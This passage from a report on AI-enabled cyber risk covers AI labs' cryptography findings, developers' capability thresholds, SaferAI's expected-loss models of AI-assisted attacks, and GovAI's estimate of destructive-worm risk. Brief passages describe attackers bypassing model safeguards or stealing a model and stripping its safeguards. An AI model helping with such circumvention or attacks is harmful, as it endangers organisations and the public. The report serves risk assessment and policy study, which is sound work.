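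Real firms also differ from one another, and a large supplier's decisions matter far more than a typical customer's. The supplier may bear little of the cost of its mistakes. CrowdStrike's standard terms limit its liability to the fees a customer has paid, though large customers may have negotiated better terms. Kunreuther and Heal discuss liability, insurance, inspections and regulation as ways to make firms take account of the losses they impose on others. They also point out that if enough firms invest in security, the rest will find it worthwhile to follow. A large software buyer, such as a government, might start this process by requiring better security from its suppliers.

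### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Much of the internet depends on cryptography. It keeps payments and messages secret, and it lets a computer check that an update comes from the supplier. Thousands of products rely on the same few mathematical schemes, so a weakness in one scheme can affect companies that share no software.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so organisations can't remove them by fixing code and have to replace the affected schemes.

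NIST, the US standards agency, has published replacements, called post-quantum standards, that are designed to resist future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their systems to these standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), three days before the announcement, the two companies and six others, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for everyone to move faster.

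Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic "apocalypse" is imminent. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They did not say which schemes are affected or how much an attack would cost, so outsiders cannot estimate how many systems are at risk or for how long.

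Secrecy gives defenders time, but the joint statement acknowledges that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. The two companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, although these do not apply to other developers' models.

Variety is harder to achieve in cryptography than in operating systems, because two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same scheme. A bank cannot finish moving to the new standards until its customers' devices and its payment partners support them too. Old industrial equipment that no longer receives updates may never support them. The move also cannot protect encrypted data that an attacker has already copied and may later learn to read. Once the move is complete, most of the internet will depend on the new standards, so a weakness in them would again affect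 all their users.

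## Risk models that turn AI capability into expected loss

AI developers decide whether to release a new model before anyone knows what attackers will do with it. They usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to add safeguards. A test result triggers the safeguards, so developers do not have to estimate how much damage the model could do. Some researchers think developers should make that estimate anyway, and a few have tried to.

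### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with the usual safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below a threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic first had to add stronger safeguards and check that no further ones were needed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not prepare the safeguards in time. The policy is voluntary, but GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks like it.

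The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member firm's framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The table summarizes the thresholds the paper lists as of January 2026. For Microsoft and OpenAI, whose frameworks have several levels, it gives only the most serious ones.

| Developer | The AI model can … |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
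| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | Take over a well-protected company network by itself, exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, or cause widespread economic damage through scams |
| Microsoft ("Critical") | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or help experts attack hardened targets in new ways |
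| OpenAI ("High") | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a goal alone |

These frameworks change quickly. On 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Forum's report came out, Anthropic replaced the policy its entry was based on. It has since revised the new policy four times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

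Most of the thresholds concern a model's ability either to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or to carry out a whole attack without human help. The wording leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that firms have no agreed meaning for "significant" or "meaningful" help, and that nobody knows which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. It also finds that the frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

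### Should developers limit ability or harm?

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. The same test score can correspond to very different amounts of damage. For example, an AI model that exploits known flaws does more harm if organisations take 43 days to install patches than if they take three. Developers also can't use thresholds to tell how much harm a safeguard prevents, or whether two abilities that each look tolerable are dangerous together.

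Murray and colleagues would like AI developers to work more like the aviation industry. American regulators require aircraft to have less than one failure per billion flight hours that would prevent safe flight and landing. A similar rule for AI might limit the expected annual damage from a model.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that risk thresholds are hard to apply reliably because estimates of future harm are so uncertain. It considers capability thresholds more practical, though they measure risk less well. Some developers also set thresholds by the computing power used in training, which is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about danger.

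The Forum is right about the uncertainty, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. But developers using capability thresholds still have to think about harm. Google DeepMind's threshold refers directly to expected harm, and a firm that judges some amount of help to be "significant" has made a rough guess about the consequences of that help. If the firm writes that guess down as numbers, critics can see which number they disagree with. A developer could also use both approaches, with a capability test to trigger a review and a risk estimate to help decide how strict the safeguards should be.

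### Factor Analysis of Information Risk

Companies estimated cyber losses in money long before they worried about AI. The best-known standard is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the risk specialist Jack Jones developed in the 2000s and the industry body The Open Group later adopted. An analyst estimates how often attackers will act against something valuable, such as the food distributor's order database, and the probability that an attempt causes a loss. (FAIR's term for this probability is "vulnerability", which has a different meaning elsewhere in this field.) The analyst then estimates the cost of a loss, including immediate costs such as repairs and later ones such as fines. If the distributor faces 20 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of causing a $300,000 loss, its expected annual loss is $300,000. Analysts normally use ranges instead of single numbers. FAIR suits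 a company deciding what to spend on its own security, but an AI developer needs to know the total losses of all victims and how a more capable model would change them.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI, the non-profit where Murray works, applied the four-factor risk equation to nine attack scenarios. Murray and colleagues defined each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. The last column of the table shows how the estimated risk changed when attackers had the best AI of October 2025.

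| Attacker's level | Scenario | Change from the baseline risk |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur uses deceptive emails to divert invoice payments | Higher, with the largest rise |
| OC2 | A small group buys stolen passwords, takes data and demands money | Higher |
| OC2 | A small group steals passwords and sells them to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | A criminal group floods a company's online services with traffic | Higher |
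| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large business | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| OC5 | A leading state steals designs from a weapons maker | Lower |

Murray and colleagues chose scenarios that were realistic, distinct and, where possible, common in the past. They kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Their finding that risk rose in seven of the nine is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding would be for a random selection of attacks. Each scenario is also narrow, so adding the nine totals together would not give an estimate of all cyber risk.

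### How a benchmark score becomes evidence

An expert's estimate of how much AI in general helps attackers would soon be out of date, because AI keeps improving. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts how much an AI model would help attackers if it could solve a particular test problem and all easier ones. When a new model comes out, an analyst can look up its test results and use the estimates the experts already made for that level of ability.

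The problems come from two public benchmarks. Cybench consists of about 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. It had no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers made one with the help of AI, and a security expert checked part of it.

They linked each factor to the more relevant of the two benchmarks. In the small-business ransomware scenario, BountyBench informs the number of attackers, their attempts and the early steps of the attack. Cybench informs the later steps and the damage. Each step's chance of success then depends on the benchmark result, B, as well as on the step before:

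P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

where the vertical bar means "given".

Converting a real model's score into a level is awkward, because AI does not solve problems in order of difficulty. An OpenAI system had the best BountyBench result that the researchers knew of. It had found five of the 47 vulnerabilities, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers treated it as if it could find the 14 easiest, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to about the same total as those five ranks. This method credits the system with easy vulnerabilities it missed and ignores the hard ones it found.

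### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues used a two-round Delphi study to estimate the effect of AI on the small-business ransomware scenario. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of AI, this scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

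Some of the experts' disagreements were about facts that no benchmark measures. Several experts doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware groups, because newcomers also need a reputation and the trust of other criminals. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some pointed out that the payment depends mostly on what the victim can afford and whether company policy allows it.

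Covering all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so the researchers used simulated experts. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a network defender and a malware analyst. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences. For example, if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

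Neither group was entirely consistent. The simulated experts sometimes expected a more capable AI model to help attackers less. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. No data show which group was more accurate. The results for the other eight scenarios depend on the simulated experts alone.

To combine the estimates, the researchers used Monte Carlo sampling, which makes repeated random draws to get a range of results. They turned each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. For each draw, they picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get an annual loss. They repeated this 100,000 times for the simulated experts. Using one expert per draw matters because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect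 them to succeed more often.

### Ransomware against small businesses, with and without AI

In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks businesses with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group exploits a flaw in a victim's internet-facing software, copies the company's data, locks its files and demands a ransom.

The baseline starts with the number of such groups. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 individuals and groups carry out attacks with rented ransomware, 200 of them groups of the right size. They estimated that 40% of the 200 attack businesses like these, that 40% of those both steal data and lock files, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in by exploiting vulnerabilities. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

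The model assumes that each group attempts 200 attacks a year. This figure was chosen after considering three estimates, which were 150, based on the group's working hours; 350, based on the known number of successful attacks; and 400, based on the income needed to keep the members motivated. The second estimate assumed that 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, which would have raised that estimate to about 550.

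The 6.4% is the product of nine steps, with probabilities between 50% and 90%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Victims also pay a ransom in 30% of cases, at an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 to the average cost. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The next table compares the baseline's best guesses with the most likely values from the simulated experts. The last column is for AI that can solve the hardest benchmark problems in the study. The researchers did not ask about four other steps, because attackers were already at least 85% likely to complete them.

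| Factor | Baseline | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
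| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Most of the changes are small, but their effects multiply. If the four other steps stay the same, the values in the table give an annual loss of about $250 million with the AI of October 2025, nearly two and a half times the baseline, and about $550 million with the more capable AI, more than five times the baseline.

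The published totals look very different because they come from the random draws:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves the hardest problems | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million are not directly comparable, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. The distribution for the probability of success peaks at only 1.6%, a quarter of the baseline's 6.4%, even though every step the experts considered became easier.

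The expected annual loss also differs from the most likely value because it depends heavily on the highest outcomes. The top 5% of draws add more than $85 million to the average for the AI of October 2025. The two ranges overlap so much that the model is a much better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

### Results across the nine scenarios

At the higher level of AI, Murray and colleagues again found significantly more risk than with the AI of October 2025. No single factor dominated. With the AI of October 2025, the probability of success rose in seven scenarios and total risk rose in seven, but they were not all the same ones. In the scenario with purchased passwords, attacks became less likely to succeed, but total risk still increased, partly because there were more attacks.

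The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and require more servers. Murray and colleagues count each time a group tries an exploit on a particular victim as one attempt, and they put the most likely number at 250 a year even with the more capable AI. In the PaperCut campaign of August 2026, the attacker broke into 440 installations in two days. One campaign cannot establish an annual average, but it suggests the estimates for this factor were much too low for at least some attackers.

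The researchers also looked for signs that AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where more groups attacked small businesses but hardly any more attacked large ones. More attackers went after large electricity companies, but successful attacks increased more against small ones.

### Why the estimated risk fell in two scenarios

Estimated risk fell below the baseline for ransomware against large businesses and for espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts argued that AI at the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. They expected the effect to be small, but the risk estimate multiplies several factors together, so small reductions in several of them produce a larger reduction in the result.

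This is a fairly weak reason to expect less risk, because a skilled group that finds AI unhelpful can stop using it. Murray and colleagues also suspect that their method contributed to the lower estimates. In these scenarios, the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even if the best guess goes up.

A made-up example shows how. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses a distribution whose average is

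(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate is 10 attackers, with a range from 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number to 11, with a range from 8 to 15, the average is about 11. The calculated average therefore falls by more than half, even though the expert predicted more attackers.

The same problem may have made the estimated increases in the other scenarios too small. The researchers found that it also lowered the estimates for individual factors in three scenarios where total risk rose. A simple improvement would be to have the same experts estimate both the baseline and the effect of AI, so that differences in how experts express uncertainty are not mistaken for changes in risk.

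### Sparse data and static defences

Even the baseline depends on many assumptions, because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The total of 700 ransomware users, for example, comes from eight ransomware services, although Murray and colleagues estimate that about 80 exist. They reached the average ransom of $550,000 by multiplying a survey figure of $106,000 by about five, to allow for a few very large payments. Using $106,000 directly would reduce the damage per attack by only about 16%, because recovery makes up most of the cost. The number of groups matters far more, since a range from one to 40 means a fortyfold range in the total.

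The researchers checked the ransom income in their scenario against worldwide ransom payments. They estimated that the ten groups take about $20 million a year. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as these groups' members, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This makes the baseline more credible, but it tests only the ransoms, not the effect of AI.

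The models also hold defences fixed. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' use of AI because they expected attackers to adopt it faster. That may be true of schools and small businesses, but browser makers and cloud providers have already used AI to find and fix many flaws in their own software. If better patching halved attackers' chance of getting in, it would cancel most of the increase that the table implies for the AI of October 2025.

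The risk models also leave out developers' safeguards and treat attackers as having unrestricted access to the best AI. Murray and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable because people could still get around the safeguards on leading AI models. It becomes more reasonable once open-weight models catch up with the leading ones. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets such access.

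### Partial successes and shared failures

The models treat every step of an attack as necessary, so an attack counts as failed if a gang steals a company's data but fails to lock its files. The company still has to investigate, tell its customers and perhaps pay. Some ransomware groups now prefer to steal data without locking anything, so the models leave out a growing part of the damage.

The models also assume that each successful attack harms only one victim. The damage figure includes the victim's ransom, repairs and lost business, but not its customers' losses, which can be large, as NotPetya showed. The models cannot represent one compromised supplier stopping a thousand companies on the same day. Estimating that kind of loss requires a model of how failures spread, such as GovAI's model for worms.

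For the same reason, the highest figures reflect uncertainty about the *average* annual loss, not the losses in a very bad year. The 95th percentile of $1.7 billion does not mean that losses will exceed that sum in one year out of twenty. The cyber models therefore cannot yet give the probability that one year's losses will exceed a given sum, and Murray and colleagues recommend estimating rare, extreme losses separately.

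### Benchmarks that AI has outgrown

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best Cybench result it used was from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 problems that Anthropic tested. Within about six months, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all of them. For the factors linked to Cybench, the most advanced AI in the study has therefore existed since the spring of 2026, and the October 2025 column is out of date. The BountyBench result was already old when the simulations were run, and Murray and colleagues thought it probably understated what the best AI could do.

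SaferAI's method would now give Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra the same Cybench level, although GPT-6.2 Astra is much newer. The Frontier Model Forum warns of the same problem with capability thresholds, so developers who use thresholds instead of estimating harm still face it.

Harder benchmarks would help, but each one requires a new round of expert estimates. Cyber ranges seem a better basis than puzzles because they test whether AI can link the steps of an attack, which current risk models have to estimate from separate skills. But cyber ranges are slow to build, and AI can become too capable for them too, as happened with Zero Energy. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well AI can deceive people, even though the phishing scenario had the largest increase in risk.

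## A published estimate of the risk from self-spreading malware

In a July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Halstead and Righetti modelled a single attack that hits many organisations at once, a kind of event that SaferAI's models leave out. In their scenario, AI helps someone release a worm that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many machines. They count only economic losses, not harm to health or to relations between states.

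### Why worms

Halstead and Righetti began with a list of 21 cyberattacks between 1998 and 2023, each of which some public source had blamed for more than $800 million in damage. Seventeen were worms. They distrust the damage figures, because estimates for one worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion in a single congressional hearing, but they trust the trend: 13 of the 17 worms appeared before 2005. Lone hackers probably released many of those 13. ILOVEYOU, from 2000, infected about 50 million machines and took one person an estimated two weeks to write.

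Worms then became much harder to write. Email filters improved, and a change to Windows XP's update settings raised the share of users with current software from 5% to 90%. The list contains only two worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017.

Many people would still release a destructive worm if they could, but the main thing they lack seems to be the ability to develop "elite exploits". Halstead and Righetti use this term for exceptionally powerful exploits that work on very widely used software without any action by the user. Espionage and attacks on infrastructure require a much broader set of skills, so AI progress in one skill should matter less there.

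The best evidence for this bottleneck is what happened after April 2017, when an anonymous group leaked exploits that America's National Security Agency had developed. Within eleven weeks, North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia had used them in NotPetya. Prices are also evidence of the bottleneck. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an exploit of this class, and the price would collapse if tens of thousands of ordinary hackers could produce one.

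But the leak also suggests that the rest of the work is difficult. Anyone could get the tools, yet no lone hacker or criminal group is known to have built a major destructive worm from them before most machines had the patch. Even North Korea's version contained many errors. Halstead and Righetti expect an AI model that can develop such exploits to be good at the rest of the work too, because both depend on coding ability.

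Their model covers only worms whose code stays the same after release, so it excludes worms that use AI to adapt as they spread. University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a worm of this kind in an isolated laboratory in June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* and OODA Loop's *A new AI-powered computer worm*.

### What WannaCry cost

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It infected about 230,000 machines in around seven hours, locking victims' files and demanding a ransom. England's National Health Service (NHS) was one of the best-known victims. A security researcher then found and activated a "kill switch" in the code, which stopped most of the damage. The attackers received only about $250,000.

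Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of the total cost, so they made two rough ones. They put the cost of NotPetya at about $17,000 per infected machine. At the same rate, WannaCry would have cost about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. The $4 billion figure has the same weaknesses as the NotPetya total it is based on, which comes mainly from Crosignani and colleagues.

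The other estimate starts from a study that put the cost to NHS hospitals and specialist clinics at £6 million. Scaling that up to the whole world gives about $1 billion, but Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in the assumptions. The British government's estimate for the NHS was £92 million. If losses to the NHS and the world economy were proportional, the two NHS figures would imply a worldwide cost of $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

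They settle on an estimate of $1 billion to $4 billion for the cost of WannaCry. By that estimate, it cost less than the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, but it may still be the second most damaging cyberattack on record, after NotPetya.

### How bad a worm could be

Both worms could have done much more harm, but WannaCry had its kill switch, Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and the flaws they exploited already had a patch. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage from worst-case versions in three ways and compared the results with scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019.

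| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that nothing slows the spread |
| The world loses 0.5% of GDP, as Ukraine's finance minister said his country did from NotPetya | $408 billion | Nobody can verify the minister's figure |
| The world has to replace 5% of its computers, the share that a Ukrainian official said NotPetya destroyed there | $25 billion | Counts only the cost of new computers |
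| Lloyd's scenarios | $85 billion to $193 billion | The worm arrives by email, and parts of the calculation are unclear |

The third figure seems wrong. By the report's numbers, replacing 5% of two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

Halstead and Righetti consider the highest figures implausible. A worm slows as it runs out of new machines to infect, which gives owners time to disconnect and patch the rest. Costs also rise more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work, so losing the others adds less to the cost. The Lloyd's scenarios involve tens of millions of infected computers at a cost of about $2,700 each, less than a sixth of the NotPetya figure. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

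Defences have improved since then. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 machine infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect when one computer suddenly starts contacting many others. For an attack today, Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit, so better security hardly lowers the top of their range. Their lower limit is $10 billion in their discussion of damage but $1 billion in their model.

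### Capability, willingness and damage

The model uses the five levels of attacker on RAND's scale. For each level, it needs two probabilities for the coming year. Capability is the chance that an actor at that level could produce such a worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one actor at that level would release it if able. Multiplying them gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that level, and the five values combine as follows:

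chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected annual loss = chance of an attack × damage

Adding the five values would double-count years in which attackers at more than one level strike. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack would change the chance of later ones. It might frighten organisations into improving their security, or it might inspire imitators.

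The next table shows median estimates from Halstead and Righetti, and from the experts and superforecasters they surveyed, assuming no further progress in AI. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each figure in the "able" columns is the median for developing the exploit multiplied by the median for doing the rest of the work.

| Level | Able: authors | Able: experts | Able: superforecasters | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters |
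|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| OC2 | Under 0.1% | About 0% | Under 0.1% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| OC3 | 2% | Under 0.1% | 13% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| OC4 | 33% | 15% | 67% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| OC5 | 95% | 92% | 94% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

At present, the attackers most willing to release a worm are the least able to make one. Among a million hobbyists, at least one would almost certainly release a worm if they could make it. The leading states can make one but rarely have a reason to release it. A worm can spread back to the country that released it, as NotPetya did when it hit Russian companies. It is also a poor way to make money. North Korea took up to $1.5 billion in a single theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, thousands of times what WannaCry earned.

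The groups disagree most about organised criminals and terrorists, at OC3. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 4% chance that any of them would be willing to release a worm they expected to cause broad destruction, because they know of no such group that has done so. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention. This record is reasonable evidence about gangs that want money, but weaker evidence about terrorists, who may never have had the ability to release such a worm.

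These disagreements greatly affect the result. Multiplying the medians gives a 4% annual chance of an attack using the authors' figures, 26% using the superforecasters' and 38% using the experts'. These are rough guides, because a product of medians can differ from the median of each person's own result. The rate since 2009 has been about 13%. If an attack costs $50 billion, the expected annual loss is $2 billion at a 4% chance and $19 billion at 38%.

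### The survey and its hypothetical

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts.

Respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out the authors' estimates, so that those figures would not influence them. They then compared a world without further progress in AI with one in which the following is true:

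- A study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best AI enables 25% of OC2 hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort.

The study's default assumption was that the AI is an open-weight model without safeguards. With an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 hackers at OC2, its finding would mean that 2,500 to 25,000 people could gain an ability now found mainly in states and a few specialised companies.

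### Billions of dollars a year

In the model, this change adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected loss from the first major attack. Within each group of estimates, the top of the 90% range is ten to a hundred times the bottom.

Survey respondents also estimated the risk directly, which let them disagree with the structure of the model. The table gives their median answers for 2026.

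| Question | Group | Without further AI progress | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups thought the AI would multiply the risk by three to five. Respondents said this was because the AI would remove the main obstacle for many people who have less reason than states to show restraint. Several also thought that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident.

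The estimates of total damage are much less believable than the ratios. Halstead and Righetti find the estimates that assume no further AI progress implausible, because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. Very unlikely events explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss, although even $1 trillion is several times the damage from what Halstead and Righetti consider the worst plausible attack.

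### Safeguards and a four-month head start

Survey respondents were also asked how much two alternatives to unrestricted open-weight release would reduce the risk. In one, developers keep their models private and maintain safeguards against misuse. In the other, developers release a public version with the same safeguards and give an unrestricted version to four large software companies and three groups of vetted security researchers. Four months later, anyone can download the unrestricted version.

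The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion attack compared with immediate open release. Individual forecasters disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

Respondents thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers. This limited protection could still be valuable, because those attackers' abilities change most in the hypothetical. But many respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell the exploits it produced to everyone else. Companies would also find it hard to distinguish attackers from legitimate security researchers.

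Some doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to find and fix the most important flaws. Others argued that the later open release would cancel much of the benefit. Project Glasswing has since provided a partial test, with many more defenders and a longer head start. Most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers still have no known patch.

That record may be too pessimistic for worms, which depend on flaws in very widely used software. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users install patches for such software within two weeks to three months. If so, four months could be enough to protect most machines against any flaw that the defenders find and fix early, but not against flaws they miss.

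### Objections to the estimate

The survey's small size is a problem. Many of the experts' medians for capability and willingness come from four people, whom Halstead and Righetti chose partly because they were easy to reach. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report. Unlike in a Delphi study, respondents could not discuss their answers and revise them. Some experts gave a 1–5% chance that OC4 states can develop the exploits, while several others gave more than 50%, so adding one person to such a small group could move the median a long way.

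The historical rate is just as uncertain. If large worms strike at random, two in 17 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one every 70 years to one every two or three years. The two attacks were also not independent, because both used the same leaked exploits. It may be more accurate to count one serious leak since 2009, which led to two worms.

The formula can also understate the risk from large groups of attackers. Suppose ten OC2 hackers are willing to release a worm, and AI gives each an independent 25% chance of developing the exploit. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, but the model would use 25% because it treats everyone at a level as equally capable, so either all of them succeed or none do. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that including the number of actors separately might have been better.

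Other simplifications make the estimate too high. Like SaferAI's models, the formula leaves out defenders' use of AI. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to increase the risk from worms mainly in the first two weeks to three months after a more capable model appears, while users are still installing patches. The longer-term effect is unclear, but defenders could start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions.

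The report's forecast of when AI will reach the hypothetical level has aged faster than the rest of it. According to the summary, the median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though the main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative. Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier produced only two in several hundred attempts on the same flaws.

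When they published, Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had reached the level in their hypothetical, partly because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They could not rule out that an open-weight model with ability similar to Mythos would reach it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but no published trial has tested whether a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop elite exploits with such a model. RAND's trial shows that similar experiments are feasible, but this one would need more skilled participants and three months of their time.

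## How cyber catastrophe compares with other catastrophes

A worm that did $100 billion of damage would probably be the most expensive cyberattack in history. Whether it would also be a catastrophe depends on the definition, which varies widely among laws, AI developers and researchers.

### Where people draw the line

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets one of the lowest thresholds for catastrophe. It covers the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI's safety framework covers "severe harm", and *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the threshold for that at $100 billion.

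Research on global catastrophes usually looks at even larger events. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about events that kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or do intangible harm on the same scale, such as ending democracy worldwide. They contrast this definition with that of a forecasting tournament, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

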